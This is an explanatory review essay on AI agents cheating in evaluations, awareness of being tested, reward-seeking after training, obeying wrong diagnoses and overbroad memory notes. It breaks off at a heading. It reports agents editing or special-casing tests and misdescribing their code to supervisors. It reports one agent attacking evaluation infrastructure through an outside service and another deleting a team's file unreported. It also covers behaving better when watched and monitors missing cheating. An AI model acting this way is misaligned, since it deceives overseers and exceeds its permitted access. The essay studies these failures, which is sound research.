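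Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more, but in their results the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark counts only successful exploits, so a model that tried to cheat and failed would get the same score as one that stopped and reported the contradiction.

Some evidence suggests that skill accounts for part of the trend. The researchers thought agents might cheat more on harder problems, but the easier a problem was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that an agent must understand the code in a large project even to take a shortcut. If cheating is easier on easier projects, it should also be easier for more skilled models, even those no more inclined to cheat.

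Other results show that models can become less inclined to cheat while remaining just as able to. When the researchers gave agents a way to flag a task for human attention and leave, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The original scaffold had told agents to stop if the tests were wrong, but it then answered each failed submission with feedback and another turn, which was itself a small flaw.

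The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Since a few sentences of instruction can change the rate this much, it is hard to treat the tendency to cheat as a fixed property of a model, and comparisons between models may come out differently under a different prompt.

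The models also cheated in different ways. For the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of cheating on the conflicting problems. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognises the test and treats it as a special case. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well for Opus 4.1 but did not block other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for every model, but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable problems.

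Some cases are hard to classify even with the full record. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to stop database code from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and defended this as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, so it may have followed the faulty test without intending to exploit it. Across the SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating.

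### Rates in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which counts attempts to cheat rather than successes. It covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. Because hacking is the assignment, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the scope of the task or the rules forbid it. A language model checked the complete record of each run for such actions. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the following rates.

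| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability in either direction, and infers that the details of each model's training, including its alignment training, strongly affect the rate. The inference is reasonable, though a moderate trend could easily go undetected in a sample of five models that were all near the frontier. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points even if the runs were independent. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the order of the three OpenAI models could be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to explain by chance, but those two models also come from different developers.

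Many of the models had the information they needed to avoid cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. When AISI later asked models about their actions, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it chooses when to reason in writing.

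A cheating rate also gives every attempt the same weight. One task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model working on it wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage, though AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. In the table, that run would count the same as one in which a model looked up an answer online. AISI therefore argues that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same, since a stronger model may find exploits that are more damaging and harder to detect. OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that same month.

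The security company Dreadnode reported a much higher figure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so about 15% of runs under that prompt ended in a pass gained by cheating. This share is closer to AISI's range than the 37.1% figure is, although AISI also counted failed attempts.

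Kouremetis also cites an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a well-known set of such tasks. NIST examined data that had been collected for other purposes and warned that its figures cover only what its review tool detected. Estimates this far apart are a reason not to treat a difference between two evaluators' rates as a trend.

The stricter prompts in the Dreadnode experiment threatened automatic failure and listed forbidden behaviour. They lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but raised it in four models. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the infrastructure around the task. A prohibition can therefore make cheating rarer while making the remaining cheating less acceptable to operators.

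The most recent comparison points firmly towards compensation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. These are some of the results:

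| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

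GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were among the strongest public models at the time, and both are near the top of the table. Newer releases also do better than older ones in the same family. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash is a lighter tier, so that difference may reflect model size as well as release date. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the leaders means little, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is too large to be explained by any plausible error.

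Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting faulty scoring. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of build files. Faisal describes one that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A developer could train such carelessness out of a model without affecting how it treats a weak test.

The rate for Opus 5 is about 3.4 times the rate for Opus 5.5, so the total damage falls with the newer model unless its average successful exploit does at least 3.4 times as much harm. Gray Swan does not measure the harm per exploit. That harm probably changes little between models in a laboratory scenario, but outside the laboratory it depends on what people let the newer model access.

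### When the model knows that it is being tested

A model can get a low score on a cheating benchmark because it doesn't cheat in general, or only because it doesn't cheat on benchmarks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on the LessWrong forum in November 2026, gives some evidence for the second explanation. It used a honeypot, an environment with a deliberately planted temptation. In one of the two conditions, one line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

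| Model | Shortcut rate without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and 7.6 times as often with it. An evaluator whose environment looked like a behavioural test would conclude that Anthropic had almost solved the problem between two releases, while one whose environment looked less like a test would see a more modest improvement. The 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut in real work, since the model could have suspected a test in some of those runs even without the line.

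A kinder interpretation is that Fable 5.2 was responding to a hint about what people wanted. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour also signals that its conduct matters, not just its score. A model that is good at inferring what people want might treat that as an instruction not to cheat, and strict instructions have large effects on other models. Fable 5.1 hardly responded, but it could have been either worse at taking hints or less concerned about being watched. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also tested only one added line, which the author chose because it had been the most telling prompt change in earlier work. The author spent only a couple of days on the research, called it very tentative, and dropped an earlier title that described Fable 5.2 as paranoid.

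Two other observations in the same post make the improvement look narrower than it does from the benchmark scores. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 almost never cheated outside two environments. In some of the flagged runs, the model said its code used slightly different numbers from the ones it contained, and the difference mattered. The author first took these runs for grader errors because the model's description of its solution looked honest.

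The author also tried an ordinary programming task with known, exploitable flaws in its scoring, and raised the target so that the model could not easily reach it honestly. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, partly by moving work outside what the scoring measured. The author's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. One task cannot establish that, but its flaws are the type that agents meet in real work, since nobody planted them and they don't look like a trap.

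Anthropic's testing suggests that its models are increasingly aware of being tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for the two models, which are the same underlying model with stronger safeguards on Fable. In an audit described in the Mythos 5.2 system card, a second model examined each transcript, along with readings of Mythos's internal states, for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The card gives little information about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct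 a cheating rate.

This is a problem for the most reliable way of counting exploits, which is to plant them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to command-line tasks. Because the designer knows exactly where each exploit is, a program can detect its use, and no human or language model has to judge each run. But if an exploit looks planted, a capable model may leave it alone and use a less conspicuous one that the program does not check.

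### Hard problems and the temptation to cheat

Falling rates could also have a cause unrelated to honesty or awareness of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models programming problems that were new to them, in an environment hardened to prevent answer leaks. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, starting with the project's history and sometimes searching more widely across the machine. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Because none of them could succeed, the experiment measures the disposition to cheat almost independently of the skill to do it, whereas ImpossibleBench records that disposition only when the agent also has the skill to act on it.

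Whether problems could be solved honestly explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about difficulty. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on problems that were originally easy, but no honest solution could pass any problem in ImpossibleBench, so models had equal reason to cheat on all of them and the cheating rate varied with how easy it was to cheat. In Gui's environment, an honest solution existed, so models had little reason to look for an answer they could work out and went looking when they got stuck. The effect of feedback in ImpossibleBench fits this account. Allowing agents several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems from 33% to 38%, perhaps because some agents cheated only after an honest attempt had failed.

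If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, more capable models will look more honest on a fixed benchmark, even if they are just as likely to cheat when stuck. Suppose that an agent never cheats on problems it can solve and cheats on 30% of those it can't. A weak model that can't solve 50 of 100 problems will cheat on 15, while a strong model that can't solve 10 will cheat on 3. On a harder set of 100 problems, half of which it can't solve, the strong model will also cheat on 15.

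These numbers are invented, but people do give better models harder work, and raising the target in the Fable 5.2 experiment had the same effect on a small scale. A fairer comparison would match problems to each model's ability so that every model gets stuck equally often. None of the AISI or Gray Swan rates is adjusted this way. On the fixed set, the flaw still does less damage with the stronger model, so someone whose tasks never get harder would benefit from using that model.

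Gui argues that the behaviour is a learned shortcut, not a sign of intelligence. Developers train coding models on problems from real software projects and reward them when the tests pass. If the training environment leaks the answer, a model that looks for it earns the same reward as one that works it out, and so learns to look. ImpossibleBench found that models cheated more when the scaffold gave them more tools, which fits this explanation. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because most of the models' later training took place in scaffolds of that kind.

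### How training changes the disposition

A July 2026 study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, provides more direct evidence about training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend, unless the grader is flawed and rewards some other behaviour, or the model believes it does.

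The researchers therefore changed what models believed by further training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't simply state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the test. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The difference in their behaviour shows how much more the grader's supposed preferences influence the model than the leadership's do.

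Højmark and colleagues applied this method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

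If people want honesty, a grader that rewards completion instead reduces it by 16 points early in training and 78 points late. This is amplification in the sense that the same flaw causes a larger loss as training continues. A single honesty rate can mislead, because the late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Testing both copies only under that belief would have shown alignment improving with training.

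This result has an advantage over comparisons between released models, which differ in both capability and alignment training, because the copies here come from one training run with no safety training at either stage. The trend also appeared in 14 coding evaluations that set the grader's supposed preferences against those of users or developers on trivial matters, such as quotation mark style. The models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the evaluations set users' preferences against developers', with no grader involved, the models' choices changed little.

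Even so, the experiment doesn't show that capability itself creates the disposition. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever satisfies a grader, so it gives a model practice in working out what graders accept while also making it more capable. Capability from another source, such as a larger network, might not have the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the model they were optimising, the larger one exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. The o3 copies are also unlike anything OpenAI would release, since they lack the safety training that would normally accompany or follow such a run.

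But that safety training may not remove reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising bad behaviour might only teach a model that graders penalise it in that setting. The model would then behave well wherever it expected such a grader and cheat elsewhere. This account would predict Fable 5.2's sensitivity to one line about a benchmark, but a model that takes hints well could be expected to show the same sensitivity, and no one has yet run the contrastive experiment on Fable 5.2. Newer models may also recognise simpler versions of that experiment as tests. In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

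Training a model on exploits appears to strengthen its general disposition to exploit. Højmark and colleagues compared the standard version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 points in the standard version and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In IBM's vulnerability games, training on one exploit similarly transferred to others.

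The disposition to cheat can also change during use, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026), agents from six frontier models worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Seeing a cheat also teaches an agent how to do it, so that figure reflects both ability and disposition. Vaid therefore also ran experiments that changed only whether the cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and a smaller majority copied it when it was labelled as rejected. Both groups had seen the same technique, so the difference came from disposition alone.

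## Following wrong instructions

An agent can do damage without trying to cheat. For example, a developer might misread a bug and confidently point the agent to the wrong function, which the agent edits. The agent could often have caught the mistake, because it has both the code and a description of what the code should do. In the formula for obeyed flaws, the damage then depends on whether the agent notices the mistake (n) and what it does next (a).

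*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with 538 short Python programs from RunBugRun, a collection of algorithmic exercises. Each program came with a known bug, a problem description and a set of tests. Five models tried to repair every program under three conditions: with a correct diagnosis, with a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and with no diagnosis. The paper calls the diagnoses human-generated, although its appendix gives prompts for generating them.

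### One wrong diagnosis

One of the programs traces a walk around a grid. It calls a method named `to_back`, but the definition misspells the name as `to_backt`, so the program crashes whenever the walker has to turn round. According to the wrong diagnosis, the fault was in the method for turning right, and the fix was to change the case where the walker faces left, which was already correct. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that case, left the misspelling alone and passed 5 of the 99 tests. It passed 30 when given either the correct diagnosis or none.

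Counting only programs that passed every test, the five models scored as follows.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 30 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 16 |

Chance cannot explain these losses. Sonnet 4.6 repaired 175 programs with the correct diagnosis but not the wrong one, and only 13 with the wrong diagnosis but not the correct one.

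The losses combine two effects, because a model given a wrong diagnosis loses a useful hint and gains a harmful one. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), for example, 42 model versions navigating small maps reached their target in 78.84% of episodes with helpful directions and 3.77% with misleading ones, but this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is harm from the misleading directions. Jaiswal and colleagues' third condition, in which models received no diagnosis, helps separate the two effects. All five models did worse with no diagnosis than with a correct one, and the three open-weight models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder) did worse still with a wrong one. The paper's main text extends that last result to all five models, but the caption to its chart limits it to these three.

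A model can also pass the tests without resisting the wrong diagnosis. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-Coder made the change that the wrong diagnosis called for and still passed all 101 tests.

### Recognising the error without resisting it

After the repair attempts, Jaiswal and colleagues showed each model the buggy program and the wrong diagnosis again, and asked whether the diagnosis had identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly said it had not, yet they had done worse at the repairs when given that diagnosis. The researchers call this "blind obedience" and conclude that a model's judgement of an instruction doesn't influence the process that writes the code.

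On that reading, n is high and a is low. But n is the chance that the agent notices the flaw while it is working, and here the researchers' question prompted the suspicion. A model applying a diagnosis may never assess whether it is right. If so, n is low during the repair, and a prompt to check the diagnosis first might help a good deal.

The researchers also asked whether a diagnosis was correct only when it was wrong, so a model inclined to answer "incorrect" every time would have appeared to spot the errors. This is a real concern because *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests from real project histories, found that agents asked to review work could barely tell right from wrong. And because Jaiswal and colleagues scored only the code, a model that doubted the diagnosis could earn credit only by fixing the real bug, not by objecting.

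Better evidence that *a* is low comes from cases where a model recognizes a problem and fails to act on it in the same answer. *CausalT5k* (2026) gave five models flawed causal claims. The models detected the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B detected the flaw in 91.2% of cases, but in 49.5% of all cases it detected the flaw and failed to act on it. It therefore detected the flaw and acted on it in 41.7% of cases, so *n* is about 0.91 and *a* is about 0.46.

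*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that received advice while they worked. Six frontier models navigated websites, chose between online listings and selected code changes to merge, with GPT-5 as an adviser. Harmful advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 points on average. When the researchers had the models rate each advised action before taking it, every model's average rating was below zero for harmful advice and above zero for helpful advice. Unlike a mistaken developer, this adviser was trying to mislead, but the ratings show that the models could often detect the harm.

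### Repeated errors and failed recovery

Jaiswal and colleagues next measured how well the models could repair programs unaided. They gave each model up to five more passes at the programs it had failed to fix without a diagnosis, each time supplying its latest code and a failing test. Most successes came within two passes. After that, the models tended to rework the same lines, and on one program Qwen3-Coder returned identical code every time. GPT-5.3 Codex repaired the most programs in the first two passes.

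The third experiment gave the repairing model a new wrong diagnosis on each of five passes. It used only programs that an earlier wrong diagnosis had made worse, so that they failed more tests than the original buggy version. GPT-5.1 Codex wrote each diagnosis from the current code without seeing any test results, while the repairing model saw both the diagnosis and a failing test. The repairing models did not become more likely to stop following the diagnoses as evidence against them accumulated.

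Jaiswal and colleagues call this sustained obedience, but they apply that label to any program that still failed a test after the fifth pass or for which the model ran out of space for its answer. One example that they count as obedience throughout fits the label badly. Qwen3-Coder's first attempt at a short string-processing program passed 25 of 103 tests. It then followed a supposedly wrong diagnosis and deleted a special case it had added, and its score rose to 90. It ignored the next two diagnoses, acted on the fourth, which lowered its score to 13, then ignored the fifth and returned to 90.

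In the last experiment, the models no longer received the wrong diagnoses and had five unaided passes to repair the damaged code. Most of the programs stayed broken, with Qwen3-Coder leaving the most and GPT-5.3 Codex the fewest. Jaiswal and colleagues call this damage irrecoverable and attribute it to the corrupted starting point, reasoning that nothing else had changed since the second experiment.

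The last experiment used a different set of programs, though, and they were probably harder than average because the same model had already failed to fix them six times under wrong guidance. A fair comparison would also have run the model on the original buggy versions of these programs. The paper uses two definitions of "irrecoverable." In the main text, a program counts if it never passes more tests than the original buggy version did, but under the procedure in the appendix it counts if any test still fails, which produces a higher rate. Finally, the models had no copy of the original program, which a coding agent using version control could restore.

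*BOBA* makes a stronger case that mistakes compound. Its agents could complete most of the requests individually, but they completed only about half of the chains of requests, because they built later work on mistakes they had missed. Telling the agents once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, while a fresh start without that message did not. Verified code from agents was nearly as good a base for later work as human code, so the agents mainly needed to be told about the error.

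### Whether capability helps

GPT-5.3 Codex scored highest with a correct diagnosis, lost the least when given a wrong one and recovered best, which favours compensation. But it is only one model, and among the other four, the weakest, Qwen3-Coder, lost the least. Even relative to its score with a correct diagnosis, Qwen3-Coder lost less than Sonnet 4.6 (21% against 33%), though more than Codex (11%). Codex was also the only one of the five that the researchers ran with any reasoning in the main experiments, at the "low" setting, which may explain some of its advantage.

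In the paper's test on a sample of 100 programs, raising the reasoning setting from none to low to medium did not improve repairs, and for most models it made them worse. But the study capped each response at 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and many models used up the limit on reasoning before they produced any code. The comparison also used unaided repair, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that reasons for longer is better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

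The results above concern programs of a single short function. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested stronger models on larger tasks by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion ("I think the issue is in...") to problems from six existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the suggestion lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 46.7% of its original score, while 3.5 Flash lost 34.4% and 3.7 Flash only 20.0%.

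That suggests newer releases compensate better, but on SWE-bench Verified all three Gemini models lost about a tenth of their score, with no trend across releases. On Terminal-Bench, each model also wrote the misleading suggestions for its own test, so no two models faced the same ones. Wu and colleagues observed that models seemed more susceptible on easier benchmarks, where their baseline scores were higher, and they doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

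Comparisons by size within a model family suggest the opposite. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores when they are given a good step-by-step plan for each task, a bad one or none. In a typical bad plan, the early steps are harmless, a plausible mistake appears about halfway through, and the later steps build on it. The study uses AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 500 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

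| Model | Task | No plan | Bad plan | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME | 16.7% | 20.0% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 66.7% | 46.7% | −20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 76.7% | 50.0% | −26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | WebShop | 20.8% | 15.2% | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | WebShop | 25.2% | 15.4% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | WebShop | 28.6% | 17.2% | −11.4 |

The larger the model, the more a bad plan lowers its score, both in points and as a share of its unaided score. On WebShop, the largest model with a bad plan scored lower than the smallest model with no plan. The AIME figures are rough, since one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the WebShop sample is large enough to take seriously.

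*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports the same trend for misleading worked examples. Larger Qwen3 models learned better from ordinary examples but were worse at resisting misleading ones. These were base models, which have had no alignment training, so differences in that training cannot explain the trend. A likely explanation is that models that are better at learning procedures from a prompt also learn bad procedures more readily.

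Bad plans still lower the performance of frontier models. When Wang and colleagues gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 on four kinds of task, scores fell in all twelve combinations of model and task, by between 2.3 and 43.3 points. Models scored higher with plans that began well and then turned bad than with wholly bad ones in eleven combinations, but in six they still scored lower than with no plan. In ten, they also scored lower than with plans that stopped where the bad part would have begun.

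### Training a model to be selective

Wang and colleagues then tried to train the weakness out of two of the open-weight models, Qwen3-4B for mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B for shopping. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they paired each task with a bad plan and trained the model to produce a verified correct solution anyway. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they again gave the model only bad plans and rewarded any correct result, regardless of method.

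The researchers trained the model only on bad plans and saved the good ones for the final evaluation. Training on bad plans alone cannot teach a model to tell good plans from bad, because a model that judges each plan and a model that ignores every plan will both give the right answer. Testing on good plans is the only way to find out which of the two the training produced.

| Task and stage | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
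|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AIME, with reinforcement learning added | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| WebShop, before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| WebShop, fine-tuned | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| WebShop, with reinforcement learning added | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

In mathematics, a bad plan lowered the model's score by 20.0 points before fine-tuning and by 6.7 after. But a good plan, which had raised the score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3, so the model had largely learned to disregard plans. Reinforcement learning restored about half of the benefit of good plans, but the harm from bad ones rose again to 16.7 points. In shopping, bad plans became almost harmless, while the benefit of good ones shrank from 10.4 points to 2.8, partly because the trained model did better without a plan and so had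 less to gain from one.

In one example from the paper, the task was to count the permutations of six numbers whose order divides 6, where the order is how many times a permutation must be applied to put everything back in place. The plan started with the right condition but then switched to permutations whose order equals 6. Before training, the model noticed the inconsistency but followed the plan anyway. Training overcame this, raising the number of correct solutions from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 after fine-tuning and all 16 after reinforcement learning.

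The effect beyond plans was mixed. In groups of four agents working on AIME problems, messages from teammates led the original model to correct a wrong answer twice in 150 episodes and the fine-tuned one 11 times. The fully trained shopping model answered 13.3% of questions correctly with a false note in memory, up from 10.0%. But its score without any note rose slightly more, from 21.1% to 25.6%, so the false note lowered its score by at least as much as before. Agents can also create this hazard themselves by writing overbroad notes.

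### The price of overriding

Whether such training helps overall depends on how often the guidance is wrong. Let p be the share of plans that are good. On average, the original model would solve 24p + 14(1 − p) of the 30 AIME problems, and the fine-tuned one 21p + 20(1 − p). The two are equal when p is two thirds, so fine-tuning helps only if more than a third of the plans are bad, and few teams would tolerate instructions that poor. The version with reinforcement learning added matches the original on good plans and beats it on bad ones. In shopping, the fully trained model does better than the original unless more than about 95% of plans are good. The AIME thresholds would shift if a handful of answers changed, but the difference between the two tasks suggests that the performance a model loses on good plans by learning to resist bad ones can vary.

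A model can make little use of good advice and still follow bad advice, so models don't fall on a single scale from trusting to sceptical. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, good advice raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by only 3.3 points on average, the smallest gain of the six models, yet harmful advice lowered its score in web navigation by 75 points. The exact size of that drop means little because there were only four navigation tasks.

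Instructing a model to be careful takes fewer resources than training it. Wu and colleagues found that a standing instruction to watch for misdirected requests recovered only part of the loss. Robinson and colleagues had more success with a scaffold that asks the model to estimate the value of the advised action. The scaffold uses these estimates to update a measure of how useful the adviser is, then weighs that measure against the agent's own ability at the task. With harmful advice, the agent performed about as well as it did with no advice, and it kept most of the benefit of good advice. In terms of the formula, the scaffold raises *a* because it makes the final decision in place of the model, which judges advice well but acts poorly on that judgement.

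All these remedies depend on the agent's judgement being right, but sometimes the person giving an odd instruction knows something that the agent doesn't. Microsoft Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, did so and Microsoft wanted the two to be compatible. An agent that knew the calendar perfectly and overrode an instruction to preserve this error would break that compatibility. It couldn't learn the reason for the instruction from the rules of the calendar, so unless the code or its documentation recorded it, the agent would have to ask.

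## Carrying old notes into new situations

Suppose the agent does ask about 1900, learns that the spreadsheet has to match Lotus 1-2-3, and makes a note so that it won't have to ask again. If it writes "in spreadsheet files, treat 1900 as a leap year", the note will do no harm. But if it leaves out "in spreadsheet files", it will introduce an error into the first genealogy database it works on, even though nobody gave it a wrong instruction and the rule was right for the spreadsheet.

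Agents need notes because a language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the scaffold stores it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes how this works for Claude. The agent gets a directory of files and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete them. An automatic instruction tells it to check the directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. The page also advises developers to delete files that no agent has opened for a long time. This removes forgotten notes, but an overbroad note probably applies to so many tasks that the agent opens it too often for it to be deleted.

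### How a note loses its condition

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the situations in which the lesson from the original session is warranted and the situations that the wording of the note covers. A note is overbroad if it covers a situation in which the lesson is not warranted.

In their minimal example, acting without asking is appropriate in the original context c₀ and harmful everywhere else, where checking first is safe. The agent can write either of two notes:

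**m_full = (act, c₀)**

**m_gist = (act, ·)**

An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with m_full, because c₀ is the only context where it acts without asking. With m_gist it acts without asking in every context, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the share of its tasks that fall outside the original context. If 30 of its 100 tasks fall outside that context, it does harm in those 30.

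Summaries often drop conditions in this way. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant whose memory held two authorised emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance and the other granting a colleague £25,000. The summariser merged them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent concluded from its experience that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire or an oven, although many such tasks call for cooling.

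The agent can also overgeneralise later, when it reads a note, by inferring a wider rule even though the note keeps its condition. Liang and colleagues call this read-time overgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the write-time kind, in which the note itself is too broad. A raw transcript of the original session still contains the condition, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

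Greater capability could make this problem better or worse. A more capable agent should be better at writing the condition down and at seeing that a new task lies outside it. But an agent that follows its notes more reliably will also misapply an overly broad note at a rate closer to the full P(x ≠ c₀).

### Permission to skip a question

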